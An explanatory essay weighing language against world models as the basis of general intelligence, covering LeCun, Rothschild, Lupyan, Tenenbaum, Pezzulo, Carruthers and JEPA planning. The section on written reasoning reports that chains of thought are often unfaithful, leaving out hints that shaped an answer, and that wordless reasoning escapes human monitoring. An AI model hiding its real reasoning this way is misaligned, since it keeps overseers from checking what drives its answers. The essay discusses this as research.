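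Riley's considered position was narrower than his essay's reception suggests. He later wrote that more linguistic data would not be enough to deliver the all-knowing robots the industry promises. Someone could agree with that and still think LLMs reason.

### Money for world models (2026)

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years. His new company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), launched in March 2026 to build world models, with $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July he was still calling LLMs a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He has technical reasons for preferring to predict the world rather than words, but investors are also attracted by the commercial uses, since robots and self-driving cars need to anticipate how objects move.

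Other companies raised money on similar grounds. In June, Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million funding round for Odyssey ML, a start-up that simulates the physical world (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others founded in 2024, had raised about $1 billion by September, when AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Li on the company's founding belief: "The universe isn't made up of words, it's made of real things".

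LeCun and Li make different claims, though they are often grouped together. Li said that language alone isn't sufficient, which leaves room for it to be necessary, or at least very useful. LeCun thinks the whole approach leads nowhere. Others left language modelling for less philosophical reasons, and Louis Castricato's was closer to calling it a success than a mistake. He told O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, that he gave up his doctoral studies at Brown University to found a world-model company because he felt that the fundamental research on LLMs was finished and only applications remained.

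O'Brien also notes that investment in world models is small compared with the trillions of dollars investors are committing to the leading chatbot developers. Neither figure is good evidence about the nature of intelligence, because a chipmaker, for example, can profit from robots whichever theory is correct.

### What researchers expect

Surveys are a somewhat better guide to expert opinion than investments, if they use the right question. The best-known result comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research. Of the survey's 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce artificial general intelligence.

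The question behind this figure was about "current approaches", though people often cite the figure as a verdict against language. By 2025 these approaches included training on images, rewarding models for correct proofs and working code, and connecting them to search engines and other tools. A respondent who believed that language is central to intelligence might still have answered "unlikely" because models lack lasting memory or can't keep learning after training. Another might have expected current methods to succeed because they no longer relied on text alone. The answers also predate the models of late 2025 and 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

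In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language. They asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of 480 respondents, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. The question was only about understanding language, which is a lower bar than general intelligence.

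### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Many defenders of LLMs suspect that language lost its standing for a bad reason. They say people held for centuries that only a thinking being could converse freely, then dismissed conversation as a surface skill once a machine could do it. One reply to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how quickly this can happen. The commenter had seen Jones and Bergen's results but didn't want anyone to say that AI had passed until it did so under further conditions.

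Someone who accepted a test in advance acts in bad faith if they drop it after a machine passes it fairly and nothing else has changed. It is worse if they still credit humans with understanding on the same evidence. But a machine's success can also reveal a fault in the test. The machine may have passed without using the ability the test was meant to measure, or it may turn out to lack other abilities that people who pass always have. Someone who drops a test for this reason should be able to say what the fault was and what result would persuade them now.

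Chess is the standard comparison. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue took a game from the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won a match the following year. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Hofstadter said after the 1996 game that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

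He was right to change his criterion after a machine had met it. Nobody had known that brute calculation could replace a grandmaster's judgement until a machine did it. Deep Blue fitted Descartes's description of a machine with a special arrangement for one kind of action, and the fault in the test became obvious because Deep Blue could do nothing else.

The comparison works less well for language. An LLM that can hold a conversation can also write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems that its developers never prepared it for, so a critic can't dismiss it as they would Deep Blue. Someone who said in 2015 that open-ended conversation would prove understanding, and now says it is only statistics, needs a better reason for changing their mind than that a machine can now do it.

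A better reason for doubt is the importance of the persona prompt in the Turing tests. Another is that LLMs are uneven in a way that people are not. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that a person's skill at one thing usually predicts their skill at similar things, while an AI system may do brilliantly on one problem and fail at a similar one. Conversation was a good test for humans because people who could converse usually had many other abilities too, but for machines that link has to be checked separately. This unevenness is a reason to distrust inferences from conversation to other abilities, but not to dismiss the abilities that LLMs have demonstrated directly.

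The dates also clear some critics of the charge that they downgraded language because machines had learned to use it. Browning and LeCun published their doubts before any controlled test in which judges preferred the machine, and Hume and Tolman separated thought from language long before such machines existed. Critics who now ask for competence in the physical world are returning to Descartes's action test. They are more open to criticism over what would change their minds. Language models have since overcome several of the limits that Browning and LeCun listed. If a critic replaces each lost example with a new one and never names a result that would count against the theory, the theory cannot be tested.

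People who raised their opinion of language should face the same scrutiny. Before LLMs, few AI researchers expected that learning to predict text would produce a system that could do so much else. Rothschild, like Lupyan and colleagues, takes this success as a sign that language does more for thought than most people had supposed. They too made this judgement after seeing the result, which has another possible explanation. Text was the largest store of human knowledge that developers could train a network on, so the network's wide range of abilities may come from that knowledge rather than from language itself.

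## The case that language makes intelligence general

Supporters of the language-first view agree that LLMs owe much to the knowledge stored in text. But they argue that the form of that knowledge also matters, because words are unusually good for reasoning about many subjects at once. Rothschild, who makes the most detailed case, treats recent AI as an accidental experiment on minds, in which engineers trained broadly similar networks on games, images, video and text and saw what each could do.

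### Rothschild's argument

The argument has three steps. Only AI systems with extensive training on natural language reason well across many domains. They can do this because language is compact and abstract enough to make such reasoning computationally feasible. Language therefore probably helps make such reasoning feasible for humans too.

A domain is a subject such as number, location or the goals of other people. Reasoning is domain-general if it can combine several domains in one inference. In 2024 Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would start moving towards the lower side, depending on the slope and the friction, and might fall off the edge. The answer is sensible but incomplete, since a roll standing on its end would probably stay put. Rothschild only requires a system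 to draw reasonable conclusions about a wide range of subjects, and LLMs clearly do.

Someone might object that LLMs have mastered just one domain, language. Rothschild replies by imagining a fluent idiot, which has perfect grammar and keeps roughly to the topic but can't answer questions about anything. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it says that birds build nests in many states. LLMs can usually answer questions, so they must have learned more than how to form sentences.

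The claim that other systems lack this ability is harder to establish. A network that plays a video game very well has usually practised that game for hundreds of hours. People learn a new game much faster because they already know something about tools, enemies and falling objects. Predicting how a video will continue is as broad a task as predicting text, since what happens next depends on physics and on what people want. Rothschild wrote in mid-2025 that no network had learned to reason well from video alone. He said that some systems would prove him wrong, such as one that learns new games as fast as people do, or a video system with no language training whose predictions show a good grasp of causes, people and numbers. The first step of his argument therefore depends on what such systems can do now.

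The second step begins with board games, which neural networks mastered early. The moves are limited, a short description captures the whole position, and winning or losing gives a clear signal. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen has none of these advantages. Language is compact, like chess notation, but it can describe almost anything, so it gives a network something like the short description of a board position for almost any subject.

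The number of options shows how much this could help. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 possibilities at each step. A black-and-white picture only ten pixels square has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Most are meaningless speckle that a trained network would rule out, and Rothschild accepts that how probability is spread over the options matters more than their number. He thinks language has an advantage there too, because it is highly predictable.

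### A novel and half a minute of video

Rothschild illustrates the compactness of text with file sizes. Thirty seconds of video, at the quality of a very poor video call, take up about 2.5 megabytes. The whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. At that rate, the novel needs as much space as 36 seconds of video:

3 MB ÷ (2.5 MB ÷ 30 s) = 36 s

He makes a similar comparison for a single fact. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits, while a fifteen-second clip of the theft takes about 12 million, over 60,000 times as many.

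These figures show that text needs very little data to state a fact that somebody has already picked out. The message also contains information that is missing from the clip. A cyclist who has lost the key and is cutting through their own lock may look exactly like a thief, but the word "stolen" makes it clear that this was a theft.

However, as Rothschild acknowledges, the clip contains much that the message leaves out, including what the thief looked like and how the thief broke the lock, so a detective would rather have the clip. The message is also short partly because it relies on what its reader already knows, as Browning and LeCun said of sentences in general.

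File size is also a poor guide to how hard something is to predict. An hour of video from an empty room is a large file but easy to predict, whereas a random string of 24 letters, which takes up as much space as the message about the bicycle, is impossible to predict. A network that learns from video also need not reason about every pixel, because it can work out its own compact description of a scene and reason with that, as networks that recognise faces or drive cars already do to some extent. Rothschild claims that language spares a network much of this work. The evidence for this claim is the performance of actual systems, and the difference in file size only makes it plausible.

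Rothschild is more cautious about people. Steven Pinker argued in *The Language Instinct* that speech leaves so much out because mouths are slow and listeners' attention is short. Thought inside a single head would not need to economise, he argued, because thick bundles of nerve fibres carry huge amounts of information. Rothschild answers that a sparse description can make conclusions easier to draw even when there is no limit on how much can be sent. Language may therefore have been shaped partly by its usefulness for thinking.

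That is a good reply to Pinker, but it establishes only a possibility. LLMs start with much less built-in structure than children, who learn to divide the world into objects, agents and causes largely without words. Rothschild concludes that language makes some kinds of inference much easier, not that higher thought is impossible without it, so his position is compatible with much of the evidence that people can think after losing language.

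He also cites LLMs as evidence against Fodor, who held that nobody could learn a language without already having an inner code to think in. LLMs learn to reason in English without starting with one. A defender of Fodor could reply that a network might develop such a code during training, but that would concede that the code doesn't have to be there at the start.

### Words as inherited abstractions

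Rothschild explains why compact descriptions help with reasoning, and Lupyan and colleagues explain where these descriptions come from. Every language contains thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out, and these are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Hardly anyone could invent number words on their own, for instance, but children learn them along with the rest of their language.

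The word "revenge" shows how much a single abstraction can contain. It covers acts that look nothing alike, such as a knife attack and a bad restaurant review. A child who learns the word learns that people find it useful to group such acts, that an injury usually comes before them, and that another may follow. A network that has to predict the rest of a story about revenge can learn the same things.

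Lupyan and colleagues conclude that learning a language means learning a compressed model of the world. People write about recipes, quarrels and scientific findings, and a network can reduce its prediction errors across all of these by capturing some of what produced the text. The network learns a model of the world as humans experience and categorize it. This resembles the prediction view, but Lupyan and colleagues give much of the credit to the vocabulary itself, which many people have refined over generations.

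One piece of evidence is that, at least in machines, learning language can produce some of the abilities that many theorists thought were necessary for learning it. Before training, a network can't work out what a speaker is hinting at. It also doesn't relate "Mary loves John" to "John loves Mary" in a way that lets it understand one if it understands the other. LLMs develop both abilities as they learn from text.

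A compressed model leaves things out. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, 2025), Anna Ivanova of Georgia Tech reports that LLMs have consistent gaps in their physical and spatial knowledge, although text contains a surprising amount about social life. This is roughly what one would expect if the models learned from conversations and books, since people have more reason to explain why a friend is angry than how a cup feels in the hand.

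The idea also has to fit with brain imaging, which finds that the language areas hardly respond to arithmetic or to reasoning about other people's minds. Lupyan and colleagues argue that using separate brain areas doesn't show that these abilities developed independently of language, because practice can make a skill specialised. LLMs also develop specialised circuits. The circuit that makes verbs agree with nouns is probably quite different from whatever a model uses to diagnose a patient, but that doesn't mean the model's medical ability has nothing to do with language. The comparison shows that brain scans alone can't rule out a role for language in building the other areas in people, but it doesn't show that language had one.

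### Language as a meeting place for thoughts

In 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that the mind contains many modules, specialised systems that each deal with one kind of information, and that language combines their results. One module might register the shape of a room and another the colours of things in it.

Suppose one module produces the thought that a toy is in the corner with a short wall on the right, and another produces the thought that it is by a blue wall. Sentences have room for extra adjectives, so the language system can merge the two thoughts into the sentence "The toy is in the corner with a short blue wall on the right." If the person says this silently, it passes through the system for understanding speech back to the modules, which can draw further conclusions from it. Carruthers claimed only that human minds work this way, not that every possible mind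 must.

The main evidence came from experiments on how rats and people reorient themselves. A disoriented rat in a rectangular room searches for food equally often in the correct corner and in the diagonally opposite one, which has the same shape, even when colours or strong smells distinguish them. Young children make the same mistake when looking for a hidden toy. Adults use the colour of a wall to find the correct corner, but they do much worse while repeating recorded speech. Clapping along to a rhythm, which is at least as demanding, affects them relatively little.

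But chickens and monkeys can also solve the problem, and more young children solve it in a larger room. Carruthers answered that an animal could use the two kinds of information in turn, first finding the blue wall and then choosing a corner, without combining them in one thought. His answer preserves the theory but weakens the original evidence for it, because people might be using the same two-stage method.

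Critics also disagreed about the role of language. Frankish (2002), in *Language, consciousness, and cross-modular thought*, thought that the merging occurs only in inner speech and saw no evidence for Carruthers's view that it can happen unconsciously. Hampton (2002) argued that people can integrate knowledge from different domains without language, and can fail to integrate it even when they put it into words. Hampton thought language matters because it allows a culture to develop general methods of reasoning and pass them on.

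Inner speech often comes in fragments, which raises a further difficulty. *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought* objects that Carruthers's account of inner speech as the rehearsal of an action has trouble explaining them. A single word can help even when it isn't part of a sentence, as when a cook tastes the soup and silently says "salt".

That example suits a different theory, in which words are tools for thinking but thought takes place in some other medium. A word could act as a signal from one part of the brain to another, much as a speaker's words prompt thoughts in a listener. "Salt" might call up the taste, the recipe and where the jar is without expressing any of them. The experiments with repeated speech can't decide between the two theories, because keeping the language system busy would disrupt thinking whether language is its tool or its medium.

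### What written reasoning does for a machine

LLMs make the difference between a tool and a medium easier to study, because researchers can record and alter what happens inside them. A model often works through a difficult problem by writing out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. Developers strengthen this behavior through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on reasoning tasks, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) explains. Lupyan and colleagues compare these steps to inner speech and note that they improve performance on many tasks without extra training on images or other non-linguistic material.

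However, Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, another contributor to *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, describes tasks on which writing out steps makes models perform worse. He and his colleagues found them by looking at tasks on which deliberate thinking makes people perform worse.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons why the steps help when they do. The reasoning may depend on the meaning of the written words. It may instead take place in the network's internal states, which the text only partly reflects. Or writing more tokens may help simply by adding computation, because the model runs its whole network again for each one.

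Replacing a model's written steps with meaningless filler helps to separate these explanations, since filler provides extra computation but no useful content. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit. But extra computation can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal states whether its answer will be correct before it has finished writing the relevant steps. They have also improved reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for written steps. Wang concludes that internal states should be the default explanation, but acknowledges that few experiments have held computation constant.

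The written steps are also an unreliable record of how a model reaches its answer. Ordinary chains of thought are often incomplete or unfaithful, according to Wang. When a hint influences their answer, reasoning models mention it more often than other models do, but still far from always. There is a stronger case that the text is the reasoning itself when the answer has to depend on it, for instance when a separate program carries out the steps the model wrote.

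How much models need written reasoning seems to depend on the difficulty of the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports experiments that cut the written reasoning short and checked whether models could already give the answer. They often could on school-level problems in 11 languages, but rarely on competition problems, where they relied much more on the full written solution. This is close to Darwin's view that simple thoughts need no words but long trains of thought do.

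Some systems don't use words for the intermediate steps. An ordinary LLM condenses its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a single token and then reads that token back in. A method called COCONUT skips the token and feeds the numbers back directly. According to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026), this lets the system explore alternatives side by side, because a list of numbers can represent several lines of reasoning at once, whereas a written sentence usually commits the model to one. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends that AI companies track how much their models can do without written steps, since people can't monitor reasoning that never appears as text.

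These systems are evidence against the idea that machines must reason in words, but they fit better with the idea that words make the reasoning possible. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how COCONUT learns by gradually replacing written steps with wordless ones, and how a related method, CODI, learns by compressing written explanations into internal states. Both methods derive wordless reasoning from written reasoning. The experiments on school-level problems also support the idea that language makes reasoning possible. Models were much better at finding answers early in languages with plenty of training text than in languages with little, so even their unwritten reasoning depended on the language of the problem.

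### Would other training have worked as well?

Text was abundant, an advantage unrelated to the nature of language, and once training on it worked, most of the funding went there. Many common tests of reasoning also consist of written questions, which favour systems that process text. If a similar effort had gone into another kind of data, Rothschild's pattern might look different.

Rothschild replies that developers' narrow aims explain why some systems without language do only one thing, but not why systems failed at video prediction and at learning new games quickly. Companies had put a lot of work into both, and there was plenty of video online. This counts against the claim that nobody tried, but it doesn't show that the companies had found the right way to train a network on video. Language models also looked unpromising until researchers found a design that worked on a large scale.

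A direct test would compare similar networks trained with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues call for this comparison, using non-verbal versions of the tasks so that both kinds of network can be tested. They predict that the networks without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle to draw analogies, to reach a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and to learn the many skills that have no bearing on survival.

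A fair version of the comparison is hard to define. If researchers matched the amount of data, then at Rothschild's rates a million novels would equal about 10,000 hours of poor video, roughly as long as a two-year-old has been awake. They could instead match the content by simulating a small world and giving one network videos of its events and another network descriptions of them. But whoever wrote the descriptions would have to decide what was worth mentioning, so the second network would benefit from human judgement as well as from words.

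### Language or culture

The same problem affects every LLM, and some researchers think it changes who deserves the credit. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that seeing these models as intelligent agents is a mistake. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have found out. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into a number that anyone can act on without understanding how the goods are made.

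On this view, the models' success rests on libraries, the Web, the people who rate the models' answers, and a growing number of users, more than on the algorithms. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. In 2026 Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a "category error" to treat the models as agents in the making.

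The comparison explains how a system can know so much without having experienced any of it, but it is less convincing as a full account of current models. Farrell and colleagues wrote that the models simply sample and generate text and images, but developers now also reward models for correct answers, which may differ from the most common answers in the training text. AI has also contributed to solving long-standing problems in mathematics, as The Yale Review mentions, and those solutions were not in any library.

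Lupyan and colleagues agree that the intelligence of LLMs comes from the work of countless people, but they still credit language. They think human intelligence is collective in the same way, and that individuals owe less to their own mental power than to the words and customs they grow up with. If so, separating language from culture may be partly artificial, since most cultural knowledge reaches people through language. But an apprentice potter learns a good deal without language, by watching and copying, and a network could read a vast amount of small talk without learning much science or history. If a network became a good general reasoner on small talk alone, that would be strong evidence that language itself makes intelligence general.

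Another reason Farrell and colleagues give language a supporting role is that a culture can pass on only what somebody has already discovered. They trace discoveries to the abilities to perceive a changing world, act on it, and build and revise models of it, which humans partly share with other animals. For example, somebody had to notice what fire does to clay before anyone could explain how to fire a pot.

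## The case that intelligence begins with models of the world

Supporters of the world-model-first view think the essential part of intelligence is learning what follows from an action. In their view, the first person to notice what fire does to clay had already done this, and language then spread the discovery to others. Supporters disagree about where such knowledge comes from. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks brains are built to model the world. Pezzulo and colleagues emphasise what animals learn by acting, while LeCun thinks a machine could learn a great deal just by watching. Each version suggests a different way to build an intelligent machine, and one could fail without the others failing.

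### Built to make models

Tenenbaum argues that brains can model the world from the start, rather than gaining this ability by learning to predict patterns in images or sounds. In his view, it allows animals and young children to learn a lot from very little. His example is the mouse, which has a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours, no language and no large body of training data. It still works out how to get around and handle objects to reach its goals, and people find it hard to build a good mousetrap even though they can reason about mechanisms much more deeply than a mouse can.

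He calls the ability rational world modelling. An animal estimates the state of its surroundings, considers what it could do, and judges how likely each action is to bring about each result. The value of an action is then roughly:

Value = sum of [P(result | state, action) × reward of that result] − cost of the action

The probabilities can come from memories of similar situations. In a new situation, the animal has to get them by simulation, using what it knows about causes to imagine what would happen. Humans apply the same method more widely, to model other people, including those people's own models of the world, and to plan years ahead. Tenenbaum thinks language makes much of this possible, but by extending a mind that is already rational.

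He contrasts this with the industry's approach of training a simple learner on ever more data and hoping that models and reasoning will appear. He blames that approach for the uneven abilities of LLMs. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders.

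These results are good evidence that LLMs don't develop as children do. They are weaker evidence about what LLMs lack, because a system can be good at one kind of problem and bad at another for many reasons.

### From sentences to programs

Tenenbaum wants to keep LLMs but give them a smaller role. His colleagues, including Lio Wong, developed a method in which an LLM translates sentences into a probabilistic program and a separate procedure does the reasoning. A probabilistic program is code that describes how a situation could have come about, using random choices for whatever is uncertain. In the simplest case, a computer runs the program many times, keeps the runs that agree with the known facts, and counts how often a given answer occurs in them.

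One set of experiments used sports such as canoe racing. People read that Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay, saw the results of a few more races, and judged how strong Sam was or how hard Sam had tried. To answer the same question, the system needs a model of racing in which athletes differ in strength and their effort varies from race to race. It turns the statement that Val and Gale lost into a condition that every run of the model must meet, and the question about Sam into a query.

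A simplified race between two people shows what the program contributes. Suppose each rower is equally likely to be strong or weak, strong rowers always beat weak ones, and a race between equals is a toss-up. Sam beats Val. If Sam is strong, the chance of this result was 75 per cent, because Val was either weak, which made the win certain, or strong, which made it an even bet. If Sam is weak, the chance was 25 per cent. So:

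P(Sam is strong | Sam won) = 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25) = 75%

Now suppose that Val had a stomach virus and would have rowed like a weak athlete in any case. A strong Sam was certain to win and a weak Sam had an even chance:

P(Sam is strong | Sam won, Val was ill) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%

The win is now weaker evidence of Sam's strength. Tenenbaum's colleagues tested such adjustments by asking some participants to invent new factors, such as a stomach virus, a sleepless night or an energy drink, and then giving these to other participants and to the system. The system first described in words how the new factor might affect a race, then rewrote its program to include it. Its judgements were much closer to people's than those of an LLM that reasoned only in words.

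The method also works for physical scenes. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick had modelled how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. Their program reconstructed the scene in three dimensions and simulated the next few moments with an approximate physics engine, like those in video games. Without further training, it could also predict people's guesses about whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table. Tenenbaum and colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" and had an LLM write the simulation. The results matched people's judgements almost as well as before. By contrast, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported in January 2025 that leading models trained on both text and images could name the colours of blocks but struggled to match people's judgements of whether a stack was stable.

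Tenenbaum admits that in every field where these programs predict human reasoning well, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code. The canoe-racing system is meant to remove that help by having the machine build a small model for each new problem. But its information about how a stomach virus affects a rower comes from an LLM, which learned it from text. The program does the reasoning, but much of the knowledge about how the world works still comes from language. The experiments therefore support a division of labour between language and world models more than the claim that intelligence begins with models. They also measure agreement with people's judgments, which are sometimes wrong.

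### Maps made by moving

Pezzulo and colleagues would object that this system, like robots built on language models, is built in the wrong order. In living organisms, they argue, language attaches to models of the world that already exist. A child who has squeezed, dropped and broken things already has the concept when somebody says "fragile".

Their most detailed example is the brain's system for navigation. Place cells in the hippocampus typically fire when an animal is at one spot. Grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at many spots, arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Together they work like a map with coordinates. The system uses the animal's own movement to update its estimate of where the animal is, a process called path integration.

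Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are also active for places where the rat isn't. While the rat navigates, their activity sweeps ahead of its position, and while it rests, their activity traces paths elsewhere. Researchers have linked these sequences to memory and planning. Tolman inferred from rats' choices that they had a cognitive map, and recordings of this activity suggest how a brain might store and use one.

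Some of the system seems to exist before the animal has explored anything, because grid-cell activity and spontaneous sequences in the hippocampus can appear before it has any experience of navigating. Pezzulo and colleagues think the animal forms its map by starting with a ready-made pattern of activity and lining it up with the world as it moves around. Like Tenenbaum, they think brains have some built-in structure, but they give action a larger role.

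To show how such a system could lead to abstract thought, they collect experiments in which it responds to things other than places:

- Rats held down a lever while a sound changed in pitch, and let go at a target frequency. Some of the cells that mark places in a room also fired at particular pitches.
- Macaques chose between images that stood for rewards of different sizes and probabilities. Researchers treated each choice as a movement across a plane with size on one axis and probability on the other, and found a grid-like pattern in neural activity.
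- People learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, then made inferences about them. Brain scans showed a similar pattern in the entorhinal cortex.

In the last two experiments, the researchers looked for a signal that rises and falls six times as the direction of movement turns through a full circle. They expected this pattern because a hexagonal grid looks the same after every 60-degree turn.

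The rats are the most useful case here, since they have no language that could have organised the pitches for them. But a grid-like signal shows only that the brain represents two quantities somewhat as it represents space, not that reasoning about them depends on the signal. All three tasks also used quantities that vary smoothly, such as pitch or popularity, which are easy to lay out on a map. It is much less clear what the axes would be for concepts such as "revenge" or "promise".

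Pezzulo and colleagues caution that nobody knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, or whether the present approach to AI will run into fundamental limits. They add that systems that learn passively and systems that learn by acting may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. They also suspect that text dominates AI partly because it suits existing hardware: it is compact, plentiful and takes little computation to process.

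### Predicting without the pixels

LeCun's version is an engineering plan. He told Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he had spent at least ten years trying to train networks to predict video, and was surprised when prediction worked so well for text. He thinks text is easier because the list of possible next words is finite, so a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in that frame, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, can't be predicted from earlier frames.

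LeCun's solution is to stop predicting the detail. He compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, amount and temperature. The law leaves out the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could measure. He thinks that finding what is useful for prediction and discarding the rest underlies both science and intelligence.

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) applies this idea to neural networks. LeCun (2024) describes its parts in the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*. An encoder turns the current observation, such as an image, into a representation, which is a much shorter list of numbers. A predictor takes that representation and a possible action, and predicts the representation of the next observation. If the outcome is uncertain, the predictor also receives a variable whose different values produce different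 plausible outcomes. During training, the system encodes the observation that followed and adjusts its networks to bring the prediction closer to that encoding.

With this procedure, the encoder could produce the same numbers for every image. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing, a failure called collapse. One remedy is to add terms to the training objective that reward the encoder for keeping as much information about its input as possible. Other remedies limit how much information the extra variable can carry, since it could otherwise contain the answer.

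Once the system can predict, it can plan. It generates several sequences of actions, predicts where each will lead, gives each result a penalty, and picks the sequence with the lowest total. For example, a robot arm might have to move a cup 30 centimetres to the right in two moves, each of 10 or 20 centimetres. The arm can carry the cup over a hotplate at the 20-centimetre mark but must not put it down there. The task penalty is the cup's final distance from the target, and a guardrail penalty of 100 applies each time the cup lands on the hotplate.

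| Moves (cm) | Predicted positions (cm) | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | 10, 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 10, then 20 | 10, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, then 10 | 20, 30 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20, then 20 | 20, 40 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The robot chooses 10 and then 20. Two of the plans end in the right place, and it can tell them apart only because it also predicted the intermediate step. After the first move, it would look again and replan in case the cup had slipped. In a real JEPA, the positions would be learned representations instead of centimetres, and there would be far too many possible actions to list, so the system would search for a good sequence by mathematical optimisation.

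Engineers call this model predictive control, and NASA has long used it to calculate rocket trajectories. Their models are mostly equations written by hand, but LeCun wants machines to learn their own models for situations that nobody can write equations for.

Long plans are harder, and nobody makes them by planning each muscle movement. LeCun proposes using several levels of model. For a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, the top level predicts that a taxi will get the traveller to the airport and a plane to Paris. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, which works out how to reach the street and find a taxi. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said he had no idea how to get a machine to learn such levels of action for itself.

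Fei-Fei Li emphasises a different ability, which she calls spatial intelligence. It includes perceiving a three-dimensional scene, imagining how it would look from elsewhere or after a change, and acting in it. For example, people use it when they imagine how to tilt a sofa to get it through a narrow doorway. Like LeCun, Li thinks words are a poor substitute for this ability. But she wants world models to generate scenes that people can look at and move through, whereas LeCun thinks producing all this visible detail distracts from learning how the world works.

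### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument for learning from sight is a comparison of quantities. In LeCun's 2024 version, an LLM learns from 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He assumes that the child's two optic nerves have two million fibres in total, each carrying about ten bytes a second:

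16,000 h × 3,600 s × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the LLM. Training sets have grown since then, and according to Dina, LeCun estimated in July 2026 that the text came to about 10¹⁴ bytes. If the estimate for the child stays the same, the ratio falls to about 12.

The child's total is doubtful. LeCun's calculation assumes that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, but some estimates are only 1 to 10 megabits a second. At those rates, the child may have taken in less data than the language model.

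| Rate through the optic nerves | Bytes in 16,000 hours | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 12 times as much |
| 10 megabits a second | 7 × 10¹³ | about 70 per cent |
| 1 megabit a second | 7 × 10¹² | about 7 per cent |

A comment on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects, more basically, that such comparisons should include people who are blind or deafblind. If the volume of visual data explained human intelligence, people born blind would be far less intelligent than others, and they aren't. This counts against the claim that a world model takes 10¹⁵ bytes to build, but not against the claim that intelligence needs one, since people born blind still have touch, hearing and movement. The comment adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that leading AI models train on, not only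 the text.

Bytes also measure storage rather than information, and most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a post in which LeCun accepts this redundancy but argues that a network needs it to learn by prediction. If one part of a picture shows the seat and back of a chair, another part probably shows its legs, and a network can learn about chairs from that regularity. A file of random noise has no redundancy, so a network can learn nothing from it.

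LeCun is right that learning needs some redundancy, but more isn't always better. A thousand hours of film of a blank wall would add a lot of bytes and hardly any knowledge. Rothschild starts from a similar gap in size between video and text, but concludes that text is better for reasoning because it leaves so much out. We can't tell which of them is right by counting bytes. LeCun's case depends on whether video contains regularities that text lacks, and he has made specific predictions about that.

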